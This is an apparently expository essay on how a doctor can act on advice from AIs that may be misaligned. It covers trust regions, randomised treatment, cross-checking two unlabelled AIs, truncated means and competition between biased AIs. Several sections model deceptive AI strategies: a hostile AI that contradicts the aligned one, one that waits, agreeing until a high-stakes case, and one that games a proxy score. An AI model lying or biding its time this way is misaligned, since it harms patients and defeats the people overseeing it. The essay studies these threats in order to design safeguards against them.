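In Rosenthal's example, the full data show that patients do better untreated, with an average outcome of 0.25, compared with 0.125 when treated. The researcher publishes the outcomes of treated and untreated patients but leaves out a patient characteristic that affected who got treated. The lowest averages consistent with the published figures are 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, so a policymaker who looks only at the worst case wrongly chooses treatment. Rosenthal proves that in treatment problems of this kind, a researcher can steer such a policymaker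 to any treatment.

A policymaker who minimises the largest regret is just as easy to steer if everyone has to get the same treatment. The researcher only has to publish nothing. Then, as far as the policymaker knows, any treatment could have the worst possible outcome while another has the best, so every treatment has the same largest regret. The policymaker has no reason to reject the one that the researcher prefers.

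Randomising breaks this tie because, with two treatments, giving each to half the patients has at most half the largest possible regret. Suppose one treatment has the worst possible outcome and the other the best. The researcher can't falsify the data, so the policymaker can never rule this out. Giving everyone the bad treatment therefore always risks the largest possible regret, and the policymaker won't choose it.

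This protection is limited. The proof shows only that the researcher can't always steer the policymaker, and the policymaker who can't randomise is steered only because ties are broken in the researcher's favour. A hostile AI can also lie, which Rosenthal's researcher can't, so the result is more relevant to a company that chooses which statistics to publish about its AI's record. Such a company would find it harder to push a hospital into using the AI for all its patients if the hospital can use it for just some of them.

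### Objections to treating patients by lottery

The main ethical objection to splitting patients is that those with identical records would get different care. Manski replies that a lottery treats them equally *ex ante*, because each has the same chance of each treatment, but not *ex post*, because they end up with different ones. Democratic societies usually insist on equality ex post, but they make exceptions for random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. Medicine also makes an exception for randomised trials, and *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that these trials are informative because they treat equal patients unequally.

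The comparison with trials works only if the doctor runs the lottery before asking the AI. Once the AI has recommended an ablation for one patient and not for another, their records are no longer identical, and the doctor would find it much harder to tell the first patient that he had overruled the recommendation because of a lottery.

Manski also models the objection as a fixed penalty for treating people unequally. In the 30% group, when the number treated is limited to p, splitting lowers the largest regret by 0.15 per patient, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.15. With no limit, the penalty must be below 0.09.

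A doctor who can set a quota may not need a lottery. Letting the AI assign 15 treatments among all 100 patients gives the same two payoffs, 0.15 and −0.15, as letting it assign 15 among a randomly chosen half of them. But an aligned AI would then have to leave out 15 patients who it knows would benefit.

Montiel Olea and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the largest regret with as little randomising as possible. In their main example, a country decides whether to adopt a policy using noisy trial results from other countries. The policy's effect may differ between countries by up to a known amount. If the most similar country's effect could differ from the home country's by no more than about 1.25 times the standard error of its trial estimate, there is a best rule that never randomises.

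If the difference could be larger, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret. One rule from earlier work exposes only part of the population to the policy, whatever the data show. The rule that randomises least adopts the policy for everyone if the estimate is far enough above zero and for nobody if it is far enough below. In between, the share of people exposed to the policy rises linearly with the estimate. This rule randomises only if the estimated range for the policy's effect includes both benefit and harm.

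A hospital could use another hospital's results with the same AI to decide whether to split its patients. If the results showed clearly enough whether following the AI helps or harms patients, the hospital would follow it for everyone or for nobody. It would use a lottery only if the results left that in doubt.

### When the action comes in degrees

Some treatment decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to perform an ablation, but many come in degrees, such as the dose of a drug or how often to monitor a patient. When a decision comes in degrees, the doctor can be cautious with every patient instead of following the AI fully for some and ignoring it for others.

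For these decisions, Dworczak and Smolin show that the best rule has a *trust region*, a range of reported chances of benefit around the base rate. The doctor uses any report inside the region as given and replaces any report outside it with the nearest edge. With a region from 33% to 67%, for example, the doctor treats a report of 60% as 60%, but a report of 95% as 67%.

The size of the region depends on a. As an illustration, take a group in which half the patients benefit, and suppose that an honest AI's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The ideal dose is 1 for patients who benefit and 0 for the others, and the loss is the square of the gap between the actual dose and the ideal one. The best dose is then equal to the chance of benefit. Dworczak and Smolin's formula for evenly spread estimates puts the edges of the region at

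1/2 ± (1 − √(1 + a − 2a²))/(2a)

when a is at least 1/2.

| a | Trust region | Dose after a report of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 50% only | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 39% to 61% | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 33% to 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 0.95 |

The region first appears at a = 1/2 and grows steadily as a increases, but it includes the most extreme reports only when the AI is certain to be aligned. Even at a = 0.9, the doctor should take only about half of an honest AI's reports at face value.

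At a = 0.8, the trust region does better than either following every report or ignoring the AI. Compared with always giving the dose that an honest report would suggest, the average extra loss is 0.059 with the trust region, 0.083 when the doctor ignores the AI and 0.117 when the doctor follows every report.

The rule works because a hostile AI does the most damage by sending whichever report pushes the dose furthest in the wrong direction, and the edges of the region limit how far it can push. Taking moderate reports at face value doesn't increase the maximum damage, since a report at an edge would always do more harm.

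The edges are also the chances of benefit the doctor should believe after an extreme report. At a = 0.8, an aligned AI accounts for about 26 reports above 67% per 100 patients, and those patients' average chance of benefit is 84%. A hostile AI accounts for another 10, for patients whose average chance is only 25%. The average for all 36 is 67%, the upper edge. If the hostile AI spreads its false reports in the right proportions, the average is also 67% at each reported value above 67%. A doctor who expected such an AI would therefore have no reason to abandon the rule after a report of 95%.

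If the doctor can only treat or not treat, a trust region makes no difference in this group. Reports of 55% and 95% both lead to treatment, so a hostile AI gains nothing by exaggerating. By the all-or-nothing rule for two actions, the doctor should follow all of the AI's advice whenever a is above 1/2. If the doctor chooses a dose instead, then at a = 0.6 they should act on a report of 95% as if it were 55%.

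But a trust region can matter even for a yes-or-no decision if the doctor also examines the patient. Dworczak and Smolin show that varied private information can have the same effect as a finer choice of actions. A report of 99% would outweigh almost anything the doctor might find, but if the doctor treats it as 67%, the examination can still change the decision. The doctor should adjust only the AI's report and then combine it with the examination findings in the usual way.

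The region may be centred above or below the base rate, on the side where a small change in the estimate has less effect on the action. If underdosing a patient who would benefit is much worse than overdosing one who wouldn't, the doctor will already give high doses to most patients. A high report then changes the dose less than a low one does, so the region shifts upwards.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest using a trust region in radiology, where an AI reports the probability that a scan shows cancer. The hospital would use intermediate probabilities as reported and replace very high or very low ones with the nearest limit of the region. It would need other evidence, such as a further test or a second reader, before acting as if cancer were almost certainly present or absent. This would take extra time when the AI is aligned and right, but it would keep the hospital from deciding a case on a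 single false report.

To set the edges, the hospital has to know a and how often an honest AI would report each probability. The task is harder when the AI has to distinguish between several conditions. The region may then have an irregular shape, so the doctor trusts two reports but not every report between them. Dworczak and Smolin leave practical methods for computing such regions to future work.

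## When both AIs give advice and neither is labelled

Suppose the doctor hears from two AIs and knows that exactly one is aligned, but not which. The aligned AI knows who benefits and reports it truthfully, so if the two AIs agree about a patient, they must be right. If they disagree, what the doctor should do depends on what the misaligned AI is trying to achieve.

### A hostile AI that always contradicts the aligned one

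If the doctor never learns how patients fare, a hostile AI has nothing to gain by agreeing. It recommends treatment for every patient who would not benefit and advises against it for every patient who would. In a group of 100 patients with p = 0.3, if each AI is equally likely to be the aligned one, the doctor can expect these reports:

| First AI | Second AI | Patients who benefit | Patients who do not | Chance of benefit |
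|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Do not treat | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 70 = 35 | 30% |
| Do not treat | Treat | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 70 = 35 | 30% |

Either way, the patient's chance of benefit is still the base rate, so the default action is best. Questioning the AIs wouldn't help a doctor who has no other information, because the hostile AI can answer every question as an aligned AI would if the disputed patients' prospects were reversed.

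Now suppose the first AI is aligned with probability a = 0.8. If it recommends treatment and the second AI advises against it, the chance of benefit is 63%, the same as with a single adviser, because the second report is always the opposite of the first and so adds no information. The doctor faces the single-adviser problem that Fudenberg and Liang study, except that when the first AI is probably hostile, the doctor can follow the second, which is probably aligned. At a = 0.2, a doctor with only the first AI should ignore it, but a doctor with both can follow the second with a weight of 0.8.

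A doctor who sees the recommendations for the whole group can also count them. In the 30% group, the aligned AI recommends 30 treatments and a hostile AI that contradicts it every time recommends 70, so the doctor can tell which one is hostile. To stay hidden, the hostile AI has to recommend exactly 30.

| Reports | Patients | Patients who benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the aligned AI recommends treatment | 30 | 30 |
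| Only the hostile AI recommends treatment | 30 | 0 |
| Neither recommends treatment | 40 | 0 |

The doctor can't tell the first two rows apart, so there are 60 disputed patients, each with a 50% chance of benefit. With equal stakes, treating them gains nothing on average and the doctor does no better than the default.

The two lists can be valuable when the stakes are unequal. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would benefit from ablation, and an unneeded ablation is three times as bad as a needed one is good. Treating everyone, the default, is worth 80 − 60 = 20. Each AI names 20 patients to leave out, and the lists don't overlap. The 40 disputed patients have a 50% chance of benefit, which is below the treatment threshold of 75%, so the doctor leaves them all out. The other 60 all benefit, so this is worth 60. Picking one of the AIs at random and following it would be worth 40 on average.

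A hostile AI can contradict the aligned one perfectly only if it knows what the aligned one will recommend. If it knows nothing about the 30% group, it must pick its 30 patients at random, and about 9 of them will also be on the aligned AI's list. The doctor can safely treat those 9. But if the hostile AI sees the aligned AI's list first, it can avoid every name on it, so the doctor should ask both AIs at the same time. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), which studies how a decision-maker can check two experts against each other, also relies on the experts reporting simultaneously.

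### An AI that always recommends treatment

A misaligned AI might be biased toward more treatments, perhaps because its owner earns a fee for each one. Suppose the doctor knows that one of the AIs has this bias but not which one.

| Patients in the 30% group | Aligned AI | Biased AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who benefit | Treat | Treat | Agreement |
| 70 who do not | Do not treat | Treat | Disagreement |

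The doctor should treat a patient only if both AIs recommend it. The doctor then treats exactly the 30 who benefit, for a payoff of 0.3 per patient, the same as if the AIs were labelled.

The biased AI can't gain by changing its reports. If it advised against treating a patient who would benefit, it would lose a treatment. If a patient would not benefit, the aligned AI advises against treatment, which rules it out whatever the biased AI recommends. The doctor has no reason to abandon the rule either, because a disagreement always means that the aligned AI has advised against treatment.

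If the bias runs the other way, as it might with an insurer's AI, the doctor should treat whenever either AI recommends it.

A doctor who departs from the default only when both AIs recommend it never does worse than the default, whatever the misaligned AI's goals are. This holds even if the doctor is wrong about the bias and that AI is actually hostile. In the 30% group, a hostile AI could block every treatment by never agreeing to one, but the payoff would then be 0, the same as the default. In a group where most patients benefit, the equally safe rule is to treat everyone except those whom both AIs would leave out.

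This guarantee depends on the aligned AI making no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly recommends treatment for 7 of the 70 patients who would not benefit. A hostile AI that knows more could agree about those 7 and contradict it about everyone else. The doctor would then treat only those 7, none of whom would benefit.

The problem is harder if neither adviser is aligned. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, but the decision-maker doesn't learn everything unless the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate. By that reasoning, a doctor who already uses an AI that favours treatment would learn nothing from another with the same bias, but could learn something from an insurer's AI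 that is biased against treatment.

*Divide and Confer* (2025) summarises research in which punishing disagreement leads advisers with nearly identical information to reveal all of it. Treating only when both AIs agree is such a punishment, because an AI that wants more treatments loses one whenever it disagrees with the other. This doesn't work on a hostile AI, because the only outcome it dislikes is the one best for the patient, and the doctor doesn't know which outcome that is.

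### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Now suppose the misaligned AI either always recommends treatment or always advises against it, with equal probability. In the 30% group, the expected reports are:

| Reports | Patients who benefit | Patients who do not | Chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommend treatment | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Both advise against it | 0 | 35 | 0% |
| They disagree | 15 | 35 | 30% |

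When the two AIs agree, the doctor can rely on their advice and follows it. When they disagree, the chance that treatment helps stays at the base rate, so the doctor takes the default action. The expected payoff is 0.15 per patient, which is half of what an AI labelled as aligned would add. This fraction is the same in every group.

If the two directions aren't equally likely, disagreement is informative too. Let d be the probability that the misaligned AI favours treatment. The probability that the AIs disagree and the patient would benefit is p(1 − d), and the probability that they disagree and the patient would not benefit is (1 − p)d. The first is larger exactly when d is below the base rate p, so with equal stakes the doctor should treat disputed patients in that case. In the 30% group with d = 0.2, a disputed patient has a 63% chance of benefit.

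If the misaligned AI always gives the same advice, the doctor will soon identify it. Once one AI has advised for treatment in some cases and against it in others, the doctor knows that it is the aligned one. The bias stays hidden only if its direction varies from patient to patient. For example, a billing system's AI might favour treatment for well-insured patients and oppose it for the rest.

The same distinction applies when the AIs report numbers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested language models in an advice game that gave them a stated bias. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, whereas a strategic adviser would send vague messages. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Suppose an unbiased AI reports 0.40 and another, with an upward bias of 0.12, reports 0.52. A doctor who knows that the bias is upward can take the lower number,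 but one who doesn't know its direction can't tell which number is right.

### Using the doctor's own knowledge

A doctor with some independent information can sometimes rule out one of the two reports. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears from an expert and a "quack" without knowing which is which. The expert knows the true state, a number between −1 and 1, and the quack knows nothing. Each wants to be the one the judge picks. The judge has a rough estimate of the state, with a known maximum error.

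In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the range of possible states. The judge rejects any report that is too far from the estimate to be true.

| Maximum error of the judge's estimate | Chance of learning the state for certain | Chance of picking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 58% | 79% |
| 1/4 | 77% | 89% |

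If both reports are plausible, the judge has no evidence for preferring either speaker. The judge then favours the speaker with the more extreme report, because tossing a coin would encourage the quack to make moderate claims, which are more likely to look plausible. Hörner and Onuchic show that no form of debate, however elaborate, would make the judge more likely to find the expert.

The quack isn't hostile, but a hostile AI that knows the truth can choose a lie likely to pass the check. Suppose the doctor can estimate the right dose to within 15 mg, with every error in that range equally likely. The doctor discards any report more than 15 mg from this estimate and, if both reports remain, gives the dose halfway between them.

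If harm grows with the square of the error, the most damaging lie is 20 mg from the truth, because a larger lie would pass the check less often and a smaller one would do less harm. The 20 mg lie passes a third of the time, and the dose is then wrong by 10 mg. The average squared error is about 33, compared with 75 if the doctor relied on the estimate alone. So two unlabelled AIs can be worth consulting even if one is hostile, provided that the doctor knows enough to limit how large a lie can pass.

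Without such a check, averaging the two reports encourages exaggeration. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser that expects the decision-maker to consult an AI as well. The adviser shifts its recommendation away from the AI's. If the doctor averages the two, an adviser that wants a dose of 60 and expects the AI to recommend 40 will recommend 80.

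If both advisers did this on a scale from 0 to 100, one would recommend 100 and the other 0, and the doctor would give 50. People seem to combine advice roughly this way. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, the 69 participants gave weight to both AI recommendations and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

### More than two advisers

If a doctor consults three fully informed AIs and two are aligned, the doctor can follow the majority and always be right. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that with at least three advisers, there is an equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth, even those with other aims, because one adviser can't change the decision by lying when the rest agree. But the result doesn't cover advisers who coordinate their lies, and it doesn't show that advisers would settle on this equilibrium rather than another.

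*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) allows for coordinated lies and for honest experts who make mistakes. Each expert reports "high" or "low". The hostile experts know the truth and everyone else's reports, and can work together. If there are k hostile experts, the rule that minimises the largest regret is a *truncated mean*, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest.

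Suppose one of five AIs is hostile. If four recommend treatment and one does not, the doctor drops one report of each kind, and the remaining three all recommend treatment. If three recommend treatment and two do not, the doctor again drops one of each, and two of the remaining three recommend treatment, which gives an estimate of 67%.

Guo and Kong prove that this rule is best when the loss is the absolute error and the share of hostile experts is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest experts are. Hostile experts add a term to the regret that is roughly proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of all experts.

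| AIs | Hostile AIs | γ | γ/(1 − 2γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | No finite value |

With two AIs, dropping the highest and the lowest report leaves nothing to average. Adding AIs helps only if it lowers the share that are hostile. Three copies of the same model would probably all have the same aim, so the doctor could learn little about their alignment from the fact that they agree.

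### Competition between misaligned AIs

Can the doctor get good advice if none of the AIs is aligned? Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can produce it if the AIs' aims balance out. Give each AI a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The condition is that some choice of weights and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁(x, y) + … + wₖUₖ(x, y) + c − u(x, y)| ≤ ε

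for every action x and every state of the world y. Here the U's are the AIs' payoffs, u is the user's payoff and ε is the largest permitted mismatch. In other words, a weighted average of the AIs' aims has to be close to the user's aim, even if no single AI's aim is.

One of the paper's examples involves medical AIs sponsored by rival drug companies. To illustrate, suppose a patient needs either drug A or drug B, and the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor. Each AI's payoff is the doctor's payoff plus 0.6 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug, or minus 0.6 if the doctor prescribes the rival's.

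| Drug needed | Drug prescribed | Doctor's payoff | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |

Each AI always prefers its own company's drug, so neither is aligned. But in every row, the average of their two payoffs equals the doctor's payoff, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

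Suppose the doctor were choosing the right drug only 80% of the time. If either AI revealed everything it knew, the doctor would always choose correctly and gain 0.2 on average. The two AIs' payoffs would rise by 0.4 in total, so at least one of them would do better by revealing what it knew, which means the original situation wasn't an equilibrium. In general, if one aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what that AI would provide.

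This seems to conflict with the case of the hostile AI. An aligned AI and a hostile one also meet the condition, because all the weight can go on the aligned one, yet two unlabelled AIs left the doctor with the default. The results differ because Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each AI turns its information into messages. They argue that users can learn this from which product they are using and how it has behaved. A doctor who knew this could recognise the truthful AI, so the AIs would in effect be labelled.

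Combining advice from opposed AIs isn't enough if they don't respond to each other. In another of their examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's payoff is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds.

But each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the base rate alone. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just few enough that the judge still acquits after an "innocent" report. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as for convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer. Perfect information would give 2.

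To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues created 100 AI "personas" by rewording a prompt, then had them score 1,000 ethical scenarios and rate films. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single persona on the ethical scenarios and 71–75% less on the films. Simple averaging did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single persona. The researchers chose the weights using data on the preferences they were trying to match, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, so the user doesn't need to know them.

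But the personas were all trying to match the user's preferences, and a group of hostile AIs would not balance out in this way. The theorem also assumes that the AIs reach an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user draws the correct conclusions from their messages, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is demanding.

Competition is also less reliable when the AIs serve many users with different aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar condition protects every user if providers can tailor their AIs to each user. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the AIs can reveal almost nothing in equilibrium, because a provider may withhold information from all users to avoid helping some of them.

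### Learning from treated patients

So far, the doctor has never found out which AI was right. Suppose the doctor can now see whether a treatment helped, but learns nothing about patients who go untreated. The doctor can then identify the aligned AI by treating one patient the AIs disagree about. If the treatment helps, the AI that recommended it is aligned, and if it doesn't, the other one is.

A single hostile adviser could pass this test by telling the truth about that patient. Two AIs that disagree can't both pass. The doctor can therefore use a simple rule:

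1. Follow the AIs whenever they agree.
2. Treat the first patient about whom they disagree.
3. From then on, follow the AI that was right.

With equal stakes, this rule's only possible mistake is one unneeded treatment. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 compared with knowing from the start who benefits, no matter how many patients come later.

The rule extends to any number of AIs if at least one is aligned. The doctor treats a patient whenever any AI that has not yet been wrong recommends treatment. Each unneeded treatment exposes at least one misaligned AI, so with ten AIs the doctor makes at most nine such mistakes.

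The test is worthwhile if there are enough later patients for its benefits to outweigh its downsides. The table assumes that a hostile AI contradicts the aligned one about every patient, so the chance of benefit for a patient they disagree about is the base rate.

| Base rate | Average cost of the test | Gain per later patient | Later patients needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
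| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the 80% group, the test does no additional harm because the doctor would have treated the patient anyway. It also does no net harm on average in any group where the hostile AI's list must be as long as the aligned AI's, because a disputed patient then has a 50% chance of benefit.

The AIs don't need labels for this to work, but the doctor has to know that today's first AI is the same as yesterday's. If a system shuffled the two reports for each patient, what the doctor learned from one patient wouldn't help with the next.

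Real outcomes are also harder to interpret. An irregular heartbeat may stop without treatment, so a patient's recovery doesn't prove that the ablation was needed. If the aligned AI is right only 90% of the time, one clear outcome gives 9 to 1 odds that the AI it supports is the aligned one, and a second outcome supporting the same AI raises the odds to 81 to 1.

A doctor may be able to identify the aligned AI without treating anyone. Suppose an examination predicts benefit correctly 60% of the time, and the AIs disagree about 50 patients. The examination should match the aligned AI about 30 times and the hostile one about 20. If each AI was equally likely to be aligned at the start, the odds that the one with more matches is aligned are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This works only if the hostile AI can't predict the examination's mistakes. If it can, it could disagree with the aligned AI only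 about patients for whom the examination is wrong.

### A hostile AI that waits

If the first dispute exposes a hostile AI, it can lie only once before the doctor stops listening to it. It therefore has a reason to agree with the aligned AI about routine patients and wait for the decision where lying would do the most harm.

Suppose the 30% group also faces one decision with stakes 50 times as high as usual and the same 30% chance of benefit. If the hostile AI lies about a routine patient, the doctor loses 0.4 on average by treating that patient and follows the aligned AI from then on. If the hostile AI waits, both AIs have perfect records when they disagree about the large decision. The doctor then has no reason to prefer either and declines the treatment, which gives up 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average. A 3% chance of such a decision is enough to make waiting worthwhile for the hostile AI.

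Sobel describes a single adviser who earns trust to exploit it later. With two AIs, exactly one of which is hostile, a long record of agreement shouldn't raise the doctor's trust in either, because it shows only that the hostile AI has not lied yet.

Starting with small decisions and gradually moving on to larger ones would not help either. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes rise over time in a repeated advice relationship if the potential conflict of interest is large. But a patient hostile AI would agree with the other AI early on and wait for the larger stakes.

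It would be better to break the large decision into smaller ones. If the choice is whether to give 50 similar patients a new treatment, the doctor can treat one first. Then at most one patient gets an unneeded treatment because of the AIs' disagreement, and the outcome shows which AI to follow for the other 49. This isn't possible for a decision that has to be made all at once. Hospitals could also test AIs before using them. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that such tests can screen out misaligned AIs if the AIs can't tell a test from a real case.

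## When the other AI is biased, not hostile

Most single-adviser results assume that a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can. Under that assumption, the doctor should often ignore an AI that is more likely misaligned than aligned. But a misaligned AI might only be biased toward more treatments or lower costs, and still give weight to the patients' interest.

### The case for planning for the worst

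Dworczak and Smolin defend the worst-case assumption by pointing out that misalignment can take several forms, with different implications for the decision-maker. A doctor who prepares for an AI that recommends too many treatments is unprepared for one that recommends too few. A policy that does acceptably against the most harmful behaviour does at least as well against every other kind. The assumption can also be literally true, for example when an enemy intercepts and alters messages between two allies.

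Earlier models of advisers who are only sometimes truthful usually gave the untruthful adviser a known aim, such as pushing the listener's estimate upwards. Dworczak and Smolin describe one such model, by Alonso and Padró i Miquel, in which two interested parties can replace honest messages with their own. One wants citizens' estimates to be as high as possible and the other as low as possible. Citizens respond by discounting extreme messages, as in a trust region, though neither party is trying to harm them. So when a decision comes in degrees, caution about extreme reports can make sense even if nobody is hostile.

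The argument against planning for the worst is that it discards useful advice. A hostile AI would recommend treating exactly the patients whom treatment would harm, and few other aims would lead to that. An AI that earned its owner a fee per treatment would have no reason to withhold treatment from someone who needed it, and one that saved an insurer money would have no reason to approve a useless procedure.

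Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They suggest modelling it with an AI that maximises a weighted average of the doctor's payoff and some other objective.

### An AI that overvalues treatment

A simple example, which is not from either paper, shows how much a biased AI's advice can be worth. Suppose the patients' chances of benefit range evenly from 0 to 1, and the AI knows each patient's chance, q. It values the patient's payoff as the doctor does, but it also values every treatment at an extra f. It therefore treats whenever

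(2q − 1) + f > 0, which means q > (1 − f)/2.

An aligned AI has f = 0 and treats patients with a chance above 50%. With f = 0.5, the AI treats everyone with a chance above 25%. Adding up 2q − 1 over the patients it treats gives the doctor's payoff from following it:

∫ (2q − 1) dq, from q = (1 − f)/2 to q = 1, which equals (1 − f²)/4.

Following an aligned AI has a value of 1/4. The default has a value of 0, because half the patients benefit and treating everyone is worth no more than treating no one. So following the biased AI is better than ignoring it whenever f is below 1. If f is 1 or more, the AI recommends treatment for everyone, and following it is no better or worse than the default.

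| Extra value f | Treats patients with a chance above | Share treated | Payoff from following | Share of an aligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A small bias does little harm because it changes only close decisions. With f = 0.2, the AI overtreats patients whose chance of benefit is between 40% and 50%. They make up a tenth of the group, and each loses 0.1 on average from being treated, which is 0.01 per patient across the whole group. Doubling the bias doubles both the number of these patients and their average loss, so the total loss quadruples.

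A bias against treatment has the same effect. An AI that undervalues each treatment by f treats only patients whose chance is above (1 + f)/2, and the payoff is again (1 − f²)/4. In this group, the doctor needs to know only that the size of the bias is below 1, not its direction.

The weighted average that Fudenberg and Liang suggest gives a similar answer if the AI's other objective is the number of treatments. With weight w on the doctor's payoff and 1 − w on the number of treatments, the AI behaves as if f = (1 − w)/w, so following it beats the default if w is above 1/2. At w = 2/3, f is 0.5 and the doctor gets three quarters of what an aligned AI would provide. If the other objective is instead to minimize the doctor's payoff, the AI acts exactly like an aligned AI when w is above 1/2 and like a hostile one when it is below.

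The evenly spread group is a favourable case, because the default is worth nothing and there are many strong candidates for treatment. Suppose instead that the chances range evenly from 0 to 80%. The default is now to treat nobody, and following an aligned AI is worth 0.11 per patient. Following a biased AI beats the default only if f is below 0.6. At f = 0.8, following it loses 0.09 per patient, because the AI treats so many people whom the default would leave untreated.

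### What a quota does to a biased AI

In the evenly spread group, a quota of 50% removes all the loss caused by the bias. The AI places the same extra value on every treatment, so it fills the quota with the patients most likely to benefit, as an aligned AI would. This meets the condition in Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* that the two sides agree on the ranking.

A single quota works less well if the AI places more value on treating some patients than others. Suppose half the patients have generous insurance, and the AI adds 0.5 to the value of treating them but nothing for the rest. Without a quota, following the AI's advice is worth 0.219 per patient. A 50% quota for the whole group raises this only to 0.234, because the AI still gives too many places to the well-insured. A separate 50% quota for each half restores the full 0.25.

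### How unlikely does a hostile AI have to be?

Suppose the doctor thinks the AI is aligned with probability 0.3. In the evenly spread group, a hostile AI would lose 0.25 per patient, so the worst-case rule requires an alignment probability above 1/2 and tells the doctor to ignore the AI. But if the misaligned AI is actually biased with f = 0.5, following it is worth

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.1875 = 0.21 per patient.

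The doctor who assumes the worst gives up most of what an aligned AI could offer, to guard against an AI that isn't there.

The defenders' reply is that nobody has told the doctor that the AI is merely biased. To allow for this, let h be the probability that the AI is hostile, and suppose that otherwise it is biased by f. Following it beats the default if

(1 − h)(1 − f²) > h, which means h < (1 − f²)/(2 − f²).

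At f = 0.5, the doctor should follow the AI if the probability that it is hostile is below 43%. At f = 0.8, the limit is 26%. With a quota of 50%, the limit is 50% regardless of the size of the bias. So the doctor can be almost certain that the AI is misaligned and still be right to follow it, if there is good reason to think its aim overlaps with the patients' interest.

If an AI's owner earns a fee for each treatment, the doctor can at least guess the direction of the AI's bias. When the AI's aim is an accident of training, the direction is much harder to guess, and the worst-case assumption is easier to defend.

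The size of a bias may also change over time. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI that values both its owner's profit and a "proxy score", which it can raise by, for example, passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The AI diverts computing capacity towards the score until diverting another unit would lose it more in profit than it gains in score. Unlike a hostile AI, it diverts less when useful work becomes more valuable.

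But in Pinter's model, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Such a loss reduces profits but doesn't affect the AI's score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the AI. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. Pinter treats this exercise as exploratory, so it is weak evidence about real systems. Still, a hospital that measured a small bias when few others used an AI couldn't assume that the bias would stay small.

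### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also treats misalignment as a matter of degree. It weighs misalignment against the AI's accuracy and its reach, which is the range of problems and options open to it.

Handing over every possible decision is very demanding. Even if the AI's values match the doctor's, it requires what the paper calls *total trust*, which means that whenever the doctor learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, the doctor must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, the AI must also prefer one option to another whenever the doctor would, knowing the AI's beliefs and values.

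This condition is so strict because a single disagreement breaks it. If the doctor and the AI disagree about which of two options is better, the doctor would be wrong to delegate a decision between only those two. The AI with f = 0.5 achieves three quarters of the possible gain in the evenly spread group. But in a group where the chances range evenly from 25% to 50%, it would treat everyone when the doctor should treat no one, losing 0.25 per patient.

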